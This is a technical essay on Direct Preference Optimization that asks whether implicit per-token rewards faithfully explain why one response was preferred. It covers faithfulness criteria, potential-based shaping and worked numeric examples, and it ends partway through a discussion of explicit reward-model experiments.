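# Are implicit per-token rewards faithful explanations of why a response was preferred?

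## How DPO gives every token a reward

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on choices between pairs of responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of fitting a language model to people's preferences. Developers adopted it quickly, and Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained partly with DPO or one of its variants.

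After DPO training, anyone with both the trained model and the model it started from can compute a number for each token (a word or word fragment) in a response. The algebra behind DPO partly justifies calling that number a reward. Researchers colour text by these numbers and take the strongly coloured words to be the ones that made a response better or worse. If this interpretation is right, preference training also produces an explanation of every preference.

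### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A language model works on tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, punctuation marks and line breaks. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. DPO training only needs the model to process existing text and output the probability of each token in it, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

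Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better one. The smallest example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, has the prompt "The sky is", the preferred continuation "blue." and the rejected continuation "green." Lambert shows a more realistic pair in *Lecture 2*, where the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The preferred response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short wavelengths more than long ones. The rejected response attributes the colour to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". A reader could identify several faults in the rejected response, but the dataset records only which response was preferred.

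Learning from such records takes an assumption about how quality turns into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a reward $r(x,y)$, a single real number, and sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ to

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

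The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing, and DPO depends on this. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". It rules out some patterns of preference, such as judges on the whole preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

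### From rewards to the DPO loss

RLHF proceeds in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to the preference pairs, and then train the language model to produce responses that earn high rewards without straying too far from where it began. In symbols, the second stage looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

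Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen model that the trained one is compared against. It is usually the model training started from. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The positive number $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a large $\beta$ keeps the trained model close to it.

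This problem has an exact solution. Since the KL term is itself an average over responses drawn from $\pi$, it can go under the same average as the reward, and the task becomes to minimize the average of

$$\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) - r(x,y)/\beta.$$

Now define a new distribution over responses,

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

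where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimize for each prompt is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$ at all, and the first reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best model is the reference model with the probability of each response scaled up or down according to the exponential of its reward.

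As it stands the formula is of little practical use, because $Z(x)$ sums over every response the model could possibly give. DPO gets round this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. When the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other, $\beta \log Z(x)$ therefore cancels, and what remains contains only probabilities that the two language models output directly. Putting the model under training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, and asking that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible, yields the DPO loss. With $\rho(y)$ short for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y|x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, the loss for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected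 response $y_l$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big).$$

Training minimizes the average of this over all pairs. The separate reward model has gone, and so has the reinforcement learning.

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is the *implicit reward* of a response, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. The difference between them is the *margin*. The two models are identical when training begins, so every implicit reward and every margin is zero, and the loss can fall only as margins grow. The margins need not grow very large. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) compares DPO with a variant of it on pairs held out from training, and ordinary DPO reached an average margin of 0.54. Under Bradley-Terry,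 a margin of that size corresponds to the preferred response winning about 63% of the time.

The implicit reward leaves out the cancelled term, so it matches the reward in the original problem only up to a constant for each prompt. We can use it to compare two responses to the same prompt, but not responses to different prompts unless we know $Z$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if the reference model gives every response some probability, each set of reward functions that differ only by a prompt-dependent constant contains exactly one with the form of the log-ratio. The name "implicit reward" is therefore justified for whole responses.

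### From the response to its tokens

Nothing so far has mentioned individual tokens. They enter because a language model has no direct way of computing the probability of a response. It gets there one token at a time, by the chain rule of probability: the probability of the response is the probability of the first token given the prompt, times that of the second given the prompt and the first, and so on. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write it as

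$$\pi_\theta(y|x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The reference model's probability factors in the same way. Write $p_t$ for the probability that the trained model gives the token at position $t$, and $q_t$ for the probability that the reference model gives it. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the implicit reward of the response splits into one term per token:

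$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \underbrace{\beta\log\frac{p_t}{q_t}}_{\text{token score}}$$

The term under the brace is the *token score*, also called the implicit per-token reward. It is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability for a token to the reference model's, given the same prompt and preceding tokens. The score is positive when the trained model gives the token a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative when it gives a lower one. The token scores sum exactly to the response's implicit reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) expands both responses of a pair this way, with a score for every token, including commas and line breaks. Every score also has the same weight in the sum, which Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, regard as a flaw in DPO.

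An example with three tokens and $\beta = 0.1$ shows the arithmetic.

| | Trained model | Reference model | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | +0.110 |
| Second token | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Third token | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.139 |
| Whole response | 0.0075 | 0.0100 | 0.75 | −0.029 |

The first token's score is $0.1 \times \ln 3$, or about +0.110, and the third's is $0.1 \times \ln 0.25$, or about −0.139. The last row shows that adding the three scores gives −0.029, as does multiplying each model's probabilities and taking 0.1 times the log-ratio of the products. The second token is the most probable of the three under the trained model but scores zero because the reference model gives it the same probability.

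Suppose this is the preferred response of a pair and the rejected response has an implicit reward of −0.150. The margin between them is then about 0.121, and the model assigns the recorded choice a probability of 53%. The preferred response is still more likely to be chosen despite its negative implicit reward, because the loss depends only on the margin.

Once the two models are fixed, $\beta$ only sets the scale of the scores. Computing them with 0.5 instead of 0.1 would make each one five times as large without changing their proportions. During training, however, $\beta$ affects which model results. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarizing Reddit posts.

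### Scores as coloured text

The scores are easy to display as coloured text. One runs the response through both models, reads off the two probabilities at each position, computes the scores and shades the background of each token accordingly. In the example, the first token might be green, the second white and the third red. Neither model needs to have written the response, so a researcher can change a word by hand and see how the colours change. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) includes a well-known picture of this kind alongside a token-level theory of DPO. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) colours a faulty database query in the same way to show a wrong token with an exceptionally high reward. Adding up the token scores gives the implicit reward of the whole response, which is now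 routinely logged during training. Hugging Face's library, for example, records the average implicit reward of preferred and of rejected responses, and the average margin between them.

Some recent work feeds the scores back into training. Zhao and colleagues weight each token in the loss by its "token credit", which is the size of its score adjusted for the reference model's uncertainty at that position. In *TLRS-DPO*, Ji and Wan (2026) penalize tokens with unusually high log-ratios in rejected responses. They describe the result as "a transparent view" of which parts of a rejected response are at fault. If a token's score is a reward, a high score means the token improved the response, but Ji and Wan treat a high score in a rejected response as a sign of risk. Both interpretations use the same log-ratio, and the formula doesn't determine which is correct.

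An explicit reward model, the kind that RLHF trains in its first stage, does not split its reward among tokens. It also starts from a language model, but an added output layer turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and response, read at the last token, into a single number. Razin and colleagues stress that the two kinds of reward model can share the same starting model, preference pairs and Bradley-Terry loss, and differ only in how they compute the reward. One can apply the explicit model's output layer partway through a response to score the text so far, or use a separate attribution method to divide the model's output among parts of the text. Either way, somebody has to choose the procedure and justify it. DPO's division comes from the chain rule, but it is easy to forget that this division also needs to be justified.

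DPO's training labels apply to whole responses, not individual tokens, whether they come from human judges, a database check or a reward model. Liu and colleagues ran each generated query against a database and marked a response correct if the query returned the right records. Zhao and colleagues had a reward model rank five responses to each prompt and paired the best with the worst. For a pair with margin $m$, a gradient step pushes up the log-probability of every token in the preferred response and pushes down that of every token in the rejected one. It scales all of these pushes by the same factor, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, so "Rayleigh" and "the" get the same factor in the pair about the sky.

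Tokens can still end up with uneven scores, even though the loss depends only on each response's total. Training repeatedly raises the scores of words that keep appearing in preferred responses, while it pushes words common to both sides in both directions. Over thousands of pairs, the difference may add up to something like a judgement about particular words, which is what people hope the coloured texts show.

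## What it would take to explain a preference faithfully

Ji and Wan treat that hope as already fulfilled. They write that the risk values TLRS-DPO derives from the log-ratios show "which parts of a rejected response contribute most to misalignment". In their three illustrations, the high values fall on a made-up explanation, wrong numbers in a calculation and unhealthy advice.

Most readers would agree that those words are bad. Whether they explain why the response lost depends on what "why" refers to.

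### One pair, three explanations

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes two responses to a prompt asking how Lucifer got the name "morning star". The longer response opens with "That's a great question", says there are several possible explanations, and gives one: people associated the planet Venus, a bright "star" in the morning sky, with the Devil, and the association passed to Lucifer. The shorter response only describes Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. One participant in Wu's experiment chose the longer response.

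Someone who asks why a response was preferred may want the annotator's reasons, which might include that the longer response at least tries to answer the question. They may instead want to know why a DPO-trained model's implicit reward ranks the longer response higher, which means finding the features of the two texts that the reward margin depends on. Or they may want to know what training changed, meaning which words the trained model assigns higher or lower probability than the reference model does.

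These questions can have different answers. Suppose a DPO-trained model agrees with the participant and gives the scores below. The numbers are invented. The right-hand column shows the scores after someone deletes the opening compliment.

| | As written | Without the compliment |
|---|---|---|
| "That's a great question" | +0.02 | |
| Remark that several explanations are possible | +0.09 | +0.01 |
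| Account of Venus | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Longer response in total | +0.11 | +0.01 |
| Shorter response in total | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Margin | +0.07 | −0.03 |

In this example, training raised the probability of hedging after a compliment, so the hedging remark changed most and has by far the highest score. The ranking, however, depends on the compliment. Without it, the trained model gives the hedge hardly more probability than the reference model does, and the shorter response ranks higher. The account of Venus, which may be all the participant cared about, scores zero because both models give those words the same probability. A heat map of the left-hand column would highlight the hedge, which is correct as a record of what training changed but wrong as an account of what the ranking depends on or what the participant cared about.

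Training can also change a model without affecting the ranking. If it makes the final full stop more probable by the same factor in both responses, both implicit rewards rise equally and the margin between them doesn't change.

The annotator's reasons are hard to establish because people don't reliably explain their own choices. Wu asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI responses and then justify the choice. Four times per person, the justification page presented the rejected response as the chosen one, and participants missed 91% of these swaps. The participant who had chosen the Venus explanation then praised the other response for its "specific and accurate information". Some people who missed a swap still wrote justifications that matched their original choice, so written reasons can be informative, but an ordinary dataset doesn't show which ones to trust.

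Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open preference dataset, wrote a sentence or two about each choice. About half of these justifications contain words that the dataset's creators associate with correctness, about half contain words for coherence, and 31% contain words for verbosity. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, looked instead at what people reward. They analysed 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 people, who had first reported how much seven qualities, such as being factual, mattered to them. Of the text features the researchers measured, length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey never asked about it. Among responses to the same prompt, one standard deviation more length went with 5.6 more points on a 100-point scale. People also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. An annotator who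 writes "more informative" may therefore be giving an honest impression that length helped to create. (Longer responses may also simply contain more information. These are associations, and they can't separate the two.)

Similar divisions exist outside preference learning. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) contrasts loan applicants, who want to know why a model made its prediction, with biologists, who want to learn about the process behind the data. A different calculation serves each group best, though both are called Shapley values.

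### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the usual definitions. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. It can have either property without the other. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction about reoffending.

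Suppose a developer trains a text generator on explanations that people have written, and attaches it to a classifier. The generator will produce sensible explanations because it has learned what they look like, though it may have no access to what the classifier did. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this heat map than without it, because the nicer-looking highlights accompany the correct answers, even though the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the model decided.

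He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, measured the gap on explicit reward models. They had GPT-4o explain why a reward model scored one response above another. To test each explanation, they had a language model add the named feature to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation is faithful, the reward should rise after the addition and fall after the removal. Across three reward models, GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests only 35 to 38% of the time, though they correctly predicted which response the reward model had preferred in about 75 to 79% of cases. Clumsy rewriting may account for some of the failures, but the explanations also affect the pass rate, since explainers that He and colleagues trained on the results of such tests passed both 38 to 48% of the time.

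Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation would not need one. This rules out the most natural way of evaluating a coloured response, which is checking whether the colours make sense. If a DPO-trained model has learned to favour compliments, a faithful heat map should highlight them, even though that would look wrong to a reader who thinks compliments don't make a response better.

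Token scores still need testing as explanations, even though they come straight from the model's own probabilities. Researchers once treated attention weights, the numbers that govern how much a language model draws on each earlier token, as explanations for much the same reason, but later work cast doubt on them. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherent interpretability" as a claim that still has to be verified. They also argue for degrees of faithfulness, since any explanation simpler than the model will fail on some inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, points out one difficulty with verification: nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers rely on proxies that make different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts.

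### Completeness

Token scores do have one property that researchers often want from an attribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call it *completeness*. Take a model $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline input $x'$, such as an all-black image, that stands for the absence of anything to explain. An attribution gives each part of the input a number $a_i$, and it is complete if

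$$\sum_i a_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

Token scores sum to the implicit reward by the chain rule, so they are complete by construction. The reference model serves as the baseline, since substituting it for the trained model would make every score zero. Sundararajan and colleagues instead use a baseline input and keep the model fixed, while a token score compares two models on the same text. A score of zero therefore doesn't mean that removing the token would leave the margin unchanged.

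Completeness is also a weak requirement. Sundararajan and colleagues describe it as a "sanity check" on the accounting, and they give an example in which two complete methods disagree. The output is the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the baseline is $(0, 0)$, and the input is $(1, 3)$. The output therefore rises from 0 to 1, and each method divides that 1 between the two numbers. Their method, integrated gradients, moves both numbers from the baseline to the input in a straight line and credits whichever one determines the output at each point. Along that line $x_1$ is always the smaller, so it gets the whole 1. The Shapley-Shubik method switches the numbers from baseline to input one at a time and averages over both orders. The output rises only at the second switch, and each number comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets ½. Both divisions sum to 1, and Sundararajan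 and colleagues find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either.

An attribution that assigns the entire implicit reward to the last full stop and zero to every other token would be complete but useless. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for reasonably rich classes of models, attribution methods that are both complete and linear can fail to beat random guessing about how the model behaves. A method is linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of its attributions for each model. The theorem concerns inputs to a single model and doesn't transfer directly to token scores, but it shows that we can't generally presume an attribution is informative because it adds up.

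### From token scores to the annotators

The case for reading token scores as explanations of a preference has three premises:

1. The token scores sum exactly to the margin, with the rejected response's scores counted negatively.
2. The share on a token is that token's contribution to the margin.
3. The margin rests on the features that moved the annotators.

If all three hold, the strongly scored tokens show what made annotators prefer one response to the other.

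We can check that the scores sum to the margin by adding them up, without an experiment. But some of the quantities that researchers display or train on don't sum to it. The weighted scores that Zhao and colleagues train on generally don't add up to the original margin. Ji and Wan's risk values don't either, because none of them can be negative.

"Contribution" in the second premise has two senses. In a budget, each item contributes its amount to the total, and in that sense the premise repeats the first premise. An explanation needs the causal sense, in which a token's contribution is the difference it makes to the margin. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) regard confusion between attributions and causal effects as a major source of misinterpretation. In the Lucifer example, the compliment has a score of 0.02, but deleting it lowers the margin by 0.10. Jacovi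 and Goldberg observe that researchers who use heat maps as explanations generally assume that each part of the text contributes independently of the others. A language model conditions every token on all the preceding ones, so there is little reason to expect independence.

Evidence that a token causally contributed to a preference has to come from an intervention. One can delete or replace high-scoring tokens and recompute the margin, or scramble the model or its labels and check whether the scores change. The paired additions and removals used by He and colleagues would work equally well on an implicit reward. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, had earlier explained a reward model's choices by altering responses along attributes fixed in advance and examining the new comparisons. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that,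 once the question is precisely defined, repeatedly running the model on suitable inputs can outperform many elaborate attribution methods. It would also help to know whether the preference data support this division of the reward among tokens over others with the same total. Zhao and colleagues accept that the division isn't unique and adopt the log-ratio as a convention. They also acknowledge that a large score may reflect the reference model's uncertainty at that position instead of a learned preference.

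Even a perfect account of the margin might not explain the annotators' preferences. Wu trained explicit reward models on preference data after randomly swapping some of the labels. With half the labels swapped, the data contain no information about which responses people preferred, yet the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 to 0.39. A faithful explanation of that model's rankings could mention length, but this would not show that the annotators had favored longer responses. Testing the third premise would mean changing a single feature of a response, such as its length or a factual error, and checking whether people's choices and the model's margin change together. Comparing the margin with people's written reasons is a poorer test, because if length did sway the annotators, a margin based on length would satisfy the premise and still conflict with most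 of those reasons.

Ji and Wan's claim requires all of this and, because it refers to "misalignment", also assumes that annotators reject responses for being misaligned. Their illustrations show that the flagged words look bad, which is evidence of plausibility. They also report that removing token-level scoring from their method lowers accuracy on a set of school maths problems from 80.7% to 75.1%. The scores may well be useful in training, but a useful signal can be an unfaithful explanation, as Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary heat map shows.

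### Explaining a change between two models

Most of these standards come from work on a single model. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a change between two models needs its own standards, because an explanation of the updated model alone can't distinguish what the update introduced from what was there before. The paper proposes ten requirements, which include that an explanation should measure both models in the same way, identify differences that go with the change in behaviour, separate the effects of this particular training from those of any training, and pass a causal test.

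Their main example is a small language model that they fine-tuned on bad medical advice, after which it recommended urgent care less often. They used integrated gradients to find which words in a prompt influenced the response. In the fine-tuned model alone, the most influential word was "headache", which helps to explain the new model's answer. When they subtracted the original model's attributions from the fine-tuned model's, the word whose influence had grown most was "mild", which helps to explain why the answer changed. This result held over three repetitions of the training.

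A token score meets the requirement of equal measurement better than most methods do, because both models process exactly the same text. It also measures something narrower than the subtracted attributions. It shows which words the model now assigns a higher probability to, while the subtracted attributions show which words the model now relies on more. In the Lucifer example, the model relies more on the compliment and assigns a higher probability to the hedge.

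The other requirements are harder to meet. To pick out relevant differences, an explanation would have to discount changes that occur in preferred and rejected responses alike, such as a higher probability for every comma. Separating out the effects of this particular training requires what Ciaperoni and colleagues call a placebo. They fine-tuned a second copy of the model on correct medical advice with the same settings, and its rate of urgent-care recommendations did not change significantly. For DPO, a placebo could be a second model trained from the same reference model on the same pairs with randomly assigned labels. If a word scored just as highly under that model, the annotators' preferences could not be the reason for its high score.

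Ciaperoni and colleagues say that even their subtracted attributions "remain primarily correlational", so they also replaced the fine-tuned model's internal state at one late layer with the original model's while the fine-tuned model was writing. This raised recommendations of urgent care by 11.8 percentage points, while the same replacement at an early layer had no significant effect. A token score is also a difference between two models, and calling it a cause of the ranking would require a similar intervention.

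## Whether preferences fix how the reward is divided among tokens

Annotators choose between whole responses, so their choices give information only about each response's total reward. Very different token rewards can lead to exactly the same choices, whereas token scores would have a strong claim to explain the choices if only one division of the total among the tokens fitted them. *From r to Q*, by Rafailov and colleagues, works out what DPO implies about the division. Its main theorem therefore proves something weaker than that DPO discovers each token's reward, although it can be read that way.

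### Writing as a sequence of decisions

The theory treats text generation as a series of decisions, as in reinforcement learning. At each step, the *state* $s$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the *action* $a$ is the next token. Adding that token gives the new state $s'$. Each action may have a reward $r(s,a)$, and the Bradley-Terry model compares the sums of these rewards over two responses. In standard RLHF, every token has a reward of zero except the last, whose reward is the reward model's score for the whole response.

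A token may earn nothing itself and still lead to a good or bad ending, so reinforcement learning uses three further quantities. The *value* $V(s)$ measures the prospects from state $s$ onwards. The *Q-function* $Q(s,a)$ measures the prospects after choosing $a$, including the reward for $a$ itself. The *advantage* is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, or how much better $a$ is than the state's prospects in general. In DPO's problem, with its penalty for moving away from the reference model, these satisfy

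$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\beta}\Big),$$

with $V = 0$ once the response is complete. The second formula is a kind of average of $Q$ over the reference model's choices. It gives extra weight to the good ones, especially when $\beta$ is small. If only the last token earns a reward, $V(s)$ works out as $\beta$ times the log of the average of exp(final reward/$\beta$) over continuations drawn from the reference model, which is the *soft value* of the text so far. (Rafailov and colleagues include $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ in $Q$. Leaving it out gives the same results with less notation.)

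### Why the token score is an advantage

Choosing the next token is a small version of the problem that DPO solves for whole responses, with $Q$ in place of the reward. The solution has the same form:

$$\pi^*(a|s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Taking logarithms and substituting for $Q$ gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)} = Q(s,a) - V(s) = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s).$$

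The left-hand side is the token score, so at the optimum a token's score is its advantage, which is its reward plus the change in value it causes. The score equals the reward only if the token leaves the value unchanged.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the reference model answers "It is Sydney" half the time and "It is Canberra" the other half. Let the reward be −1 for "Sydney" and 0 for every other token, with $\beta = 1$. After "It is", the value is $\log(\tfrac12 e^{-1} + \tfrac12)$, or about −0.38. Both answers begin with "It is", so the value is −0.38 from the start and both words score zero. "Sydney" scores −1 + 0.38 = −0.62. "Canberra" scores +0.38, although its reward is 0. The two answers' total scores still differ by 1, as their rewards do.

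### Potential-based shaping

The difference stays the same because the values cancel. When we add up $r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$ along a response, each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. Only the rewards and $-V(\text{prompt})$ remain, and both responses have the same prompt.

This cancellation doesn't depend on $V$ being a value. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each unfinished text and zero to each finished one, and define a new reward

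$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The new rewards along a response add up to the old total minus $\Phi(\text{prompt})$. Two responses to the same prompt lose the same constant, so the Bradley-Terry model gives every pair the same probability as before. Since $\Phi$ can take any value for any unfinished text, infinitely many token-level rewards give the same preference probabilities.

This change of reward is called *potential-based shaping*, and $\Phi$ is the *potential*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied it as a way to give a learning agent extra rewards along the way. They proved that these extra rewards never change which policy is best and that, without further knowledge of the task, no other kind of extra reward is guaranteed not to. They also traced some well-known bugs in reward design to other kinds of extra reward.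 *Length Value Model* (2026) applies shaping to language models, using a predictor of response length as the potential. It describes shaping as a way to spread information about the final outcome over individual tokens without changing the final criterion.

In the Australian example, let $\Phi$ be −1 after "It is" and 0 everywhere else. The table compares the resulting reward with the original reward and the token scores.

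| | "It" | "is" | "Sydney" | "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Shaped reward | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Token score at the optimum | 0 | 0 | −0.62 | +0.38 |

In every row, "It is Canberra" scores exactly 1 higher than "It is Sydney". A heat map of the first row would show "Sydney" as the mistake, while a heat map of the second would show "is" as the mistake and "Canberra" as a recovery from it. We can't tell which row is right by comparing the two answers, however many annotators we ask.

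### What Theorem 1 proves

Two token-level rewards are equivalent if they differ only by shaping. *From r to Q* proves (Theorem 1) that, for any reference model and any positive $\beta$, every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Most of the proof is the derivation above, which shows that if $\pi$ is the optimal policy for a reward, then $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is that reward shaped with $V$ as the potential.

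This result shows that for any token-level reward behind people's choices, some language model has token scores that reproduce those choices exactly. That model is also the optimal policy for the reward. DPO therefore loses no expressive power by doing without a separate reward model.

The theorem does not show that the token scores equal the original reward, and in the example they don't. It also doesn't guarantee that training on a limited set of pairs will find the right member of the right class. Rafailov and colleagues say that the training data determine how closely the learned advantage matches the true one. Their evidence that training finds a sensible division is a few summaries in which they inserted errors and the colours highlighted those errors. They call these observations qualitative and ask for larger studies.

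A lemma in the same paper shows that rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one. The proof works backwards from the end of a response, where the two differ by known quantities. This lets us recover the reward from $Q$, but not from a language model's probabilities alone, because they don't determine $Q$. Adding the same constant to $Q$ for every possible next token leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and Rafailov and colleagues identify this constant with the potential $\Phi$.

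Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, draw a stronger conclusion. They use token scores to choose which tokens are worth training on, and write that the log-ratio "marks the contribution of each action given the current state". Their proof assumes that the reward of a response is the sum of its token rewards, and arrives at the same equation as Rafailov and colleagues. They then sum the equation over the response, which cancels the values, and conclude that DPO fits the whole-response reward with log-ratios. This is right for the total, but the values don't cancel for a single token, so its log-ratio can differ from the token reward assumed in the proof. Yang and colleagues add that, in practice, the accuracy of the scores depends on the quality of the training data.

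### Two policies with the same loss

Shaping shows that one set of preferences is compatible with many token-level rewards. DPO considers only rewards that are log-ratios, but a small example shows that these can also differ when the training pairs are the same.

Every response has two tokens. The first is A or B. C or E can follow A, and D or F can follow B. The only comparison in the training data is between AC and BD, and $\beta = 1$.

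| | Reference | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Probability of C after A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Probability of B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Probability of D after B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Probability of AC | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Probability of BD | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Scores of A and C | | +0.223, 0 | 0, +0.223 |
| Scores of B and D | | −0.182, +0.182 | 0, 0 |

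Both policies give AC an implicit reward of $\ln(0.20/0.16)$, or 0.223, and BD an implicit reward of zero. The margin is therefore 0.223 for both, and both have the same DPO loss on "AC preferred to BD", about 0.588. But policy 1 puts all of AC's reward on the first token, and policy 2 puts it all on the second. If A is a friendly opening and C is a correct fact, policy 1's heat map suggests that AC was preferred for its friendliness, while policy 2's suggests it was preferred for its accuracy.

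More training on this pair wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose nine annotators compare the responses and five choose AC. Both policies have a margin of 0.223, which corresponds to a probability of 5/9, so they fit the votes as well as any policy can. A policy can fit equally well with any probability of A from 0.2 to 0.7, as long as the later probabilities adjust to keep AC at 0.20 and BD at 0.30. The score of A can then range from about −0.69 to +0.56, so the votes don't even determine its sign.

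### What settles the division in training

The training pairs don't determine how the reward is divided among tokens, so the division depends on how the optimizer moves the model and how the network generalizes. If a model stores a separate log-odds for each of the three choices in the example (A or B, C or E, D or F), a small gradient step from the reference model on "AC preferred to BD" changes them in the proportions 1 : 0.6 : −0.5. A then receives about 62% of the increase in AC's implicit reward and C about 38%. A gets more because raising A in one response and lowering B in the other both move the same log-odds in the same direction, whereas only one response affects the log-odds for C. The annotators expressed no opinion about this split, which comes from the arithmetic of the update.

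Real networks share parameters across contexts instead of storing a separate number for each choice, so training on one response changes the scores of tokens in many others. Razin and colleagues find that, for an explicit reward model whose underlying representations stay fixed, the change in a new response's reward depends on how similar its representation is to those of the training responses. For an implicit reward, the change also depends on which tokens the responses contain. A response similar in meaning to a preferred one can even lose reward because it uses different words. A token's score can therefore reflect incidental wording in the training pairs.

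Experiments with explicit reward models show how loosely preference data constrain the division of reward among tokens. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained several models on the same preference dataset. The usual loss constrains only the output at the last token. Nikulkov added two terms, one that pulls every earlier output towards the final one and one that penalizes jumps between neighbouring tokens. Subtracting each output from the next divides the final reward among the tokens, so these terms directly affect the division.

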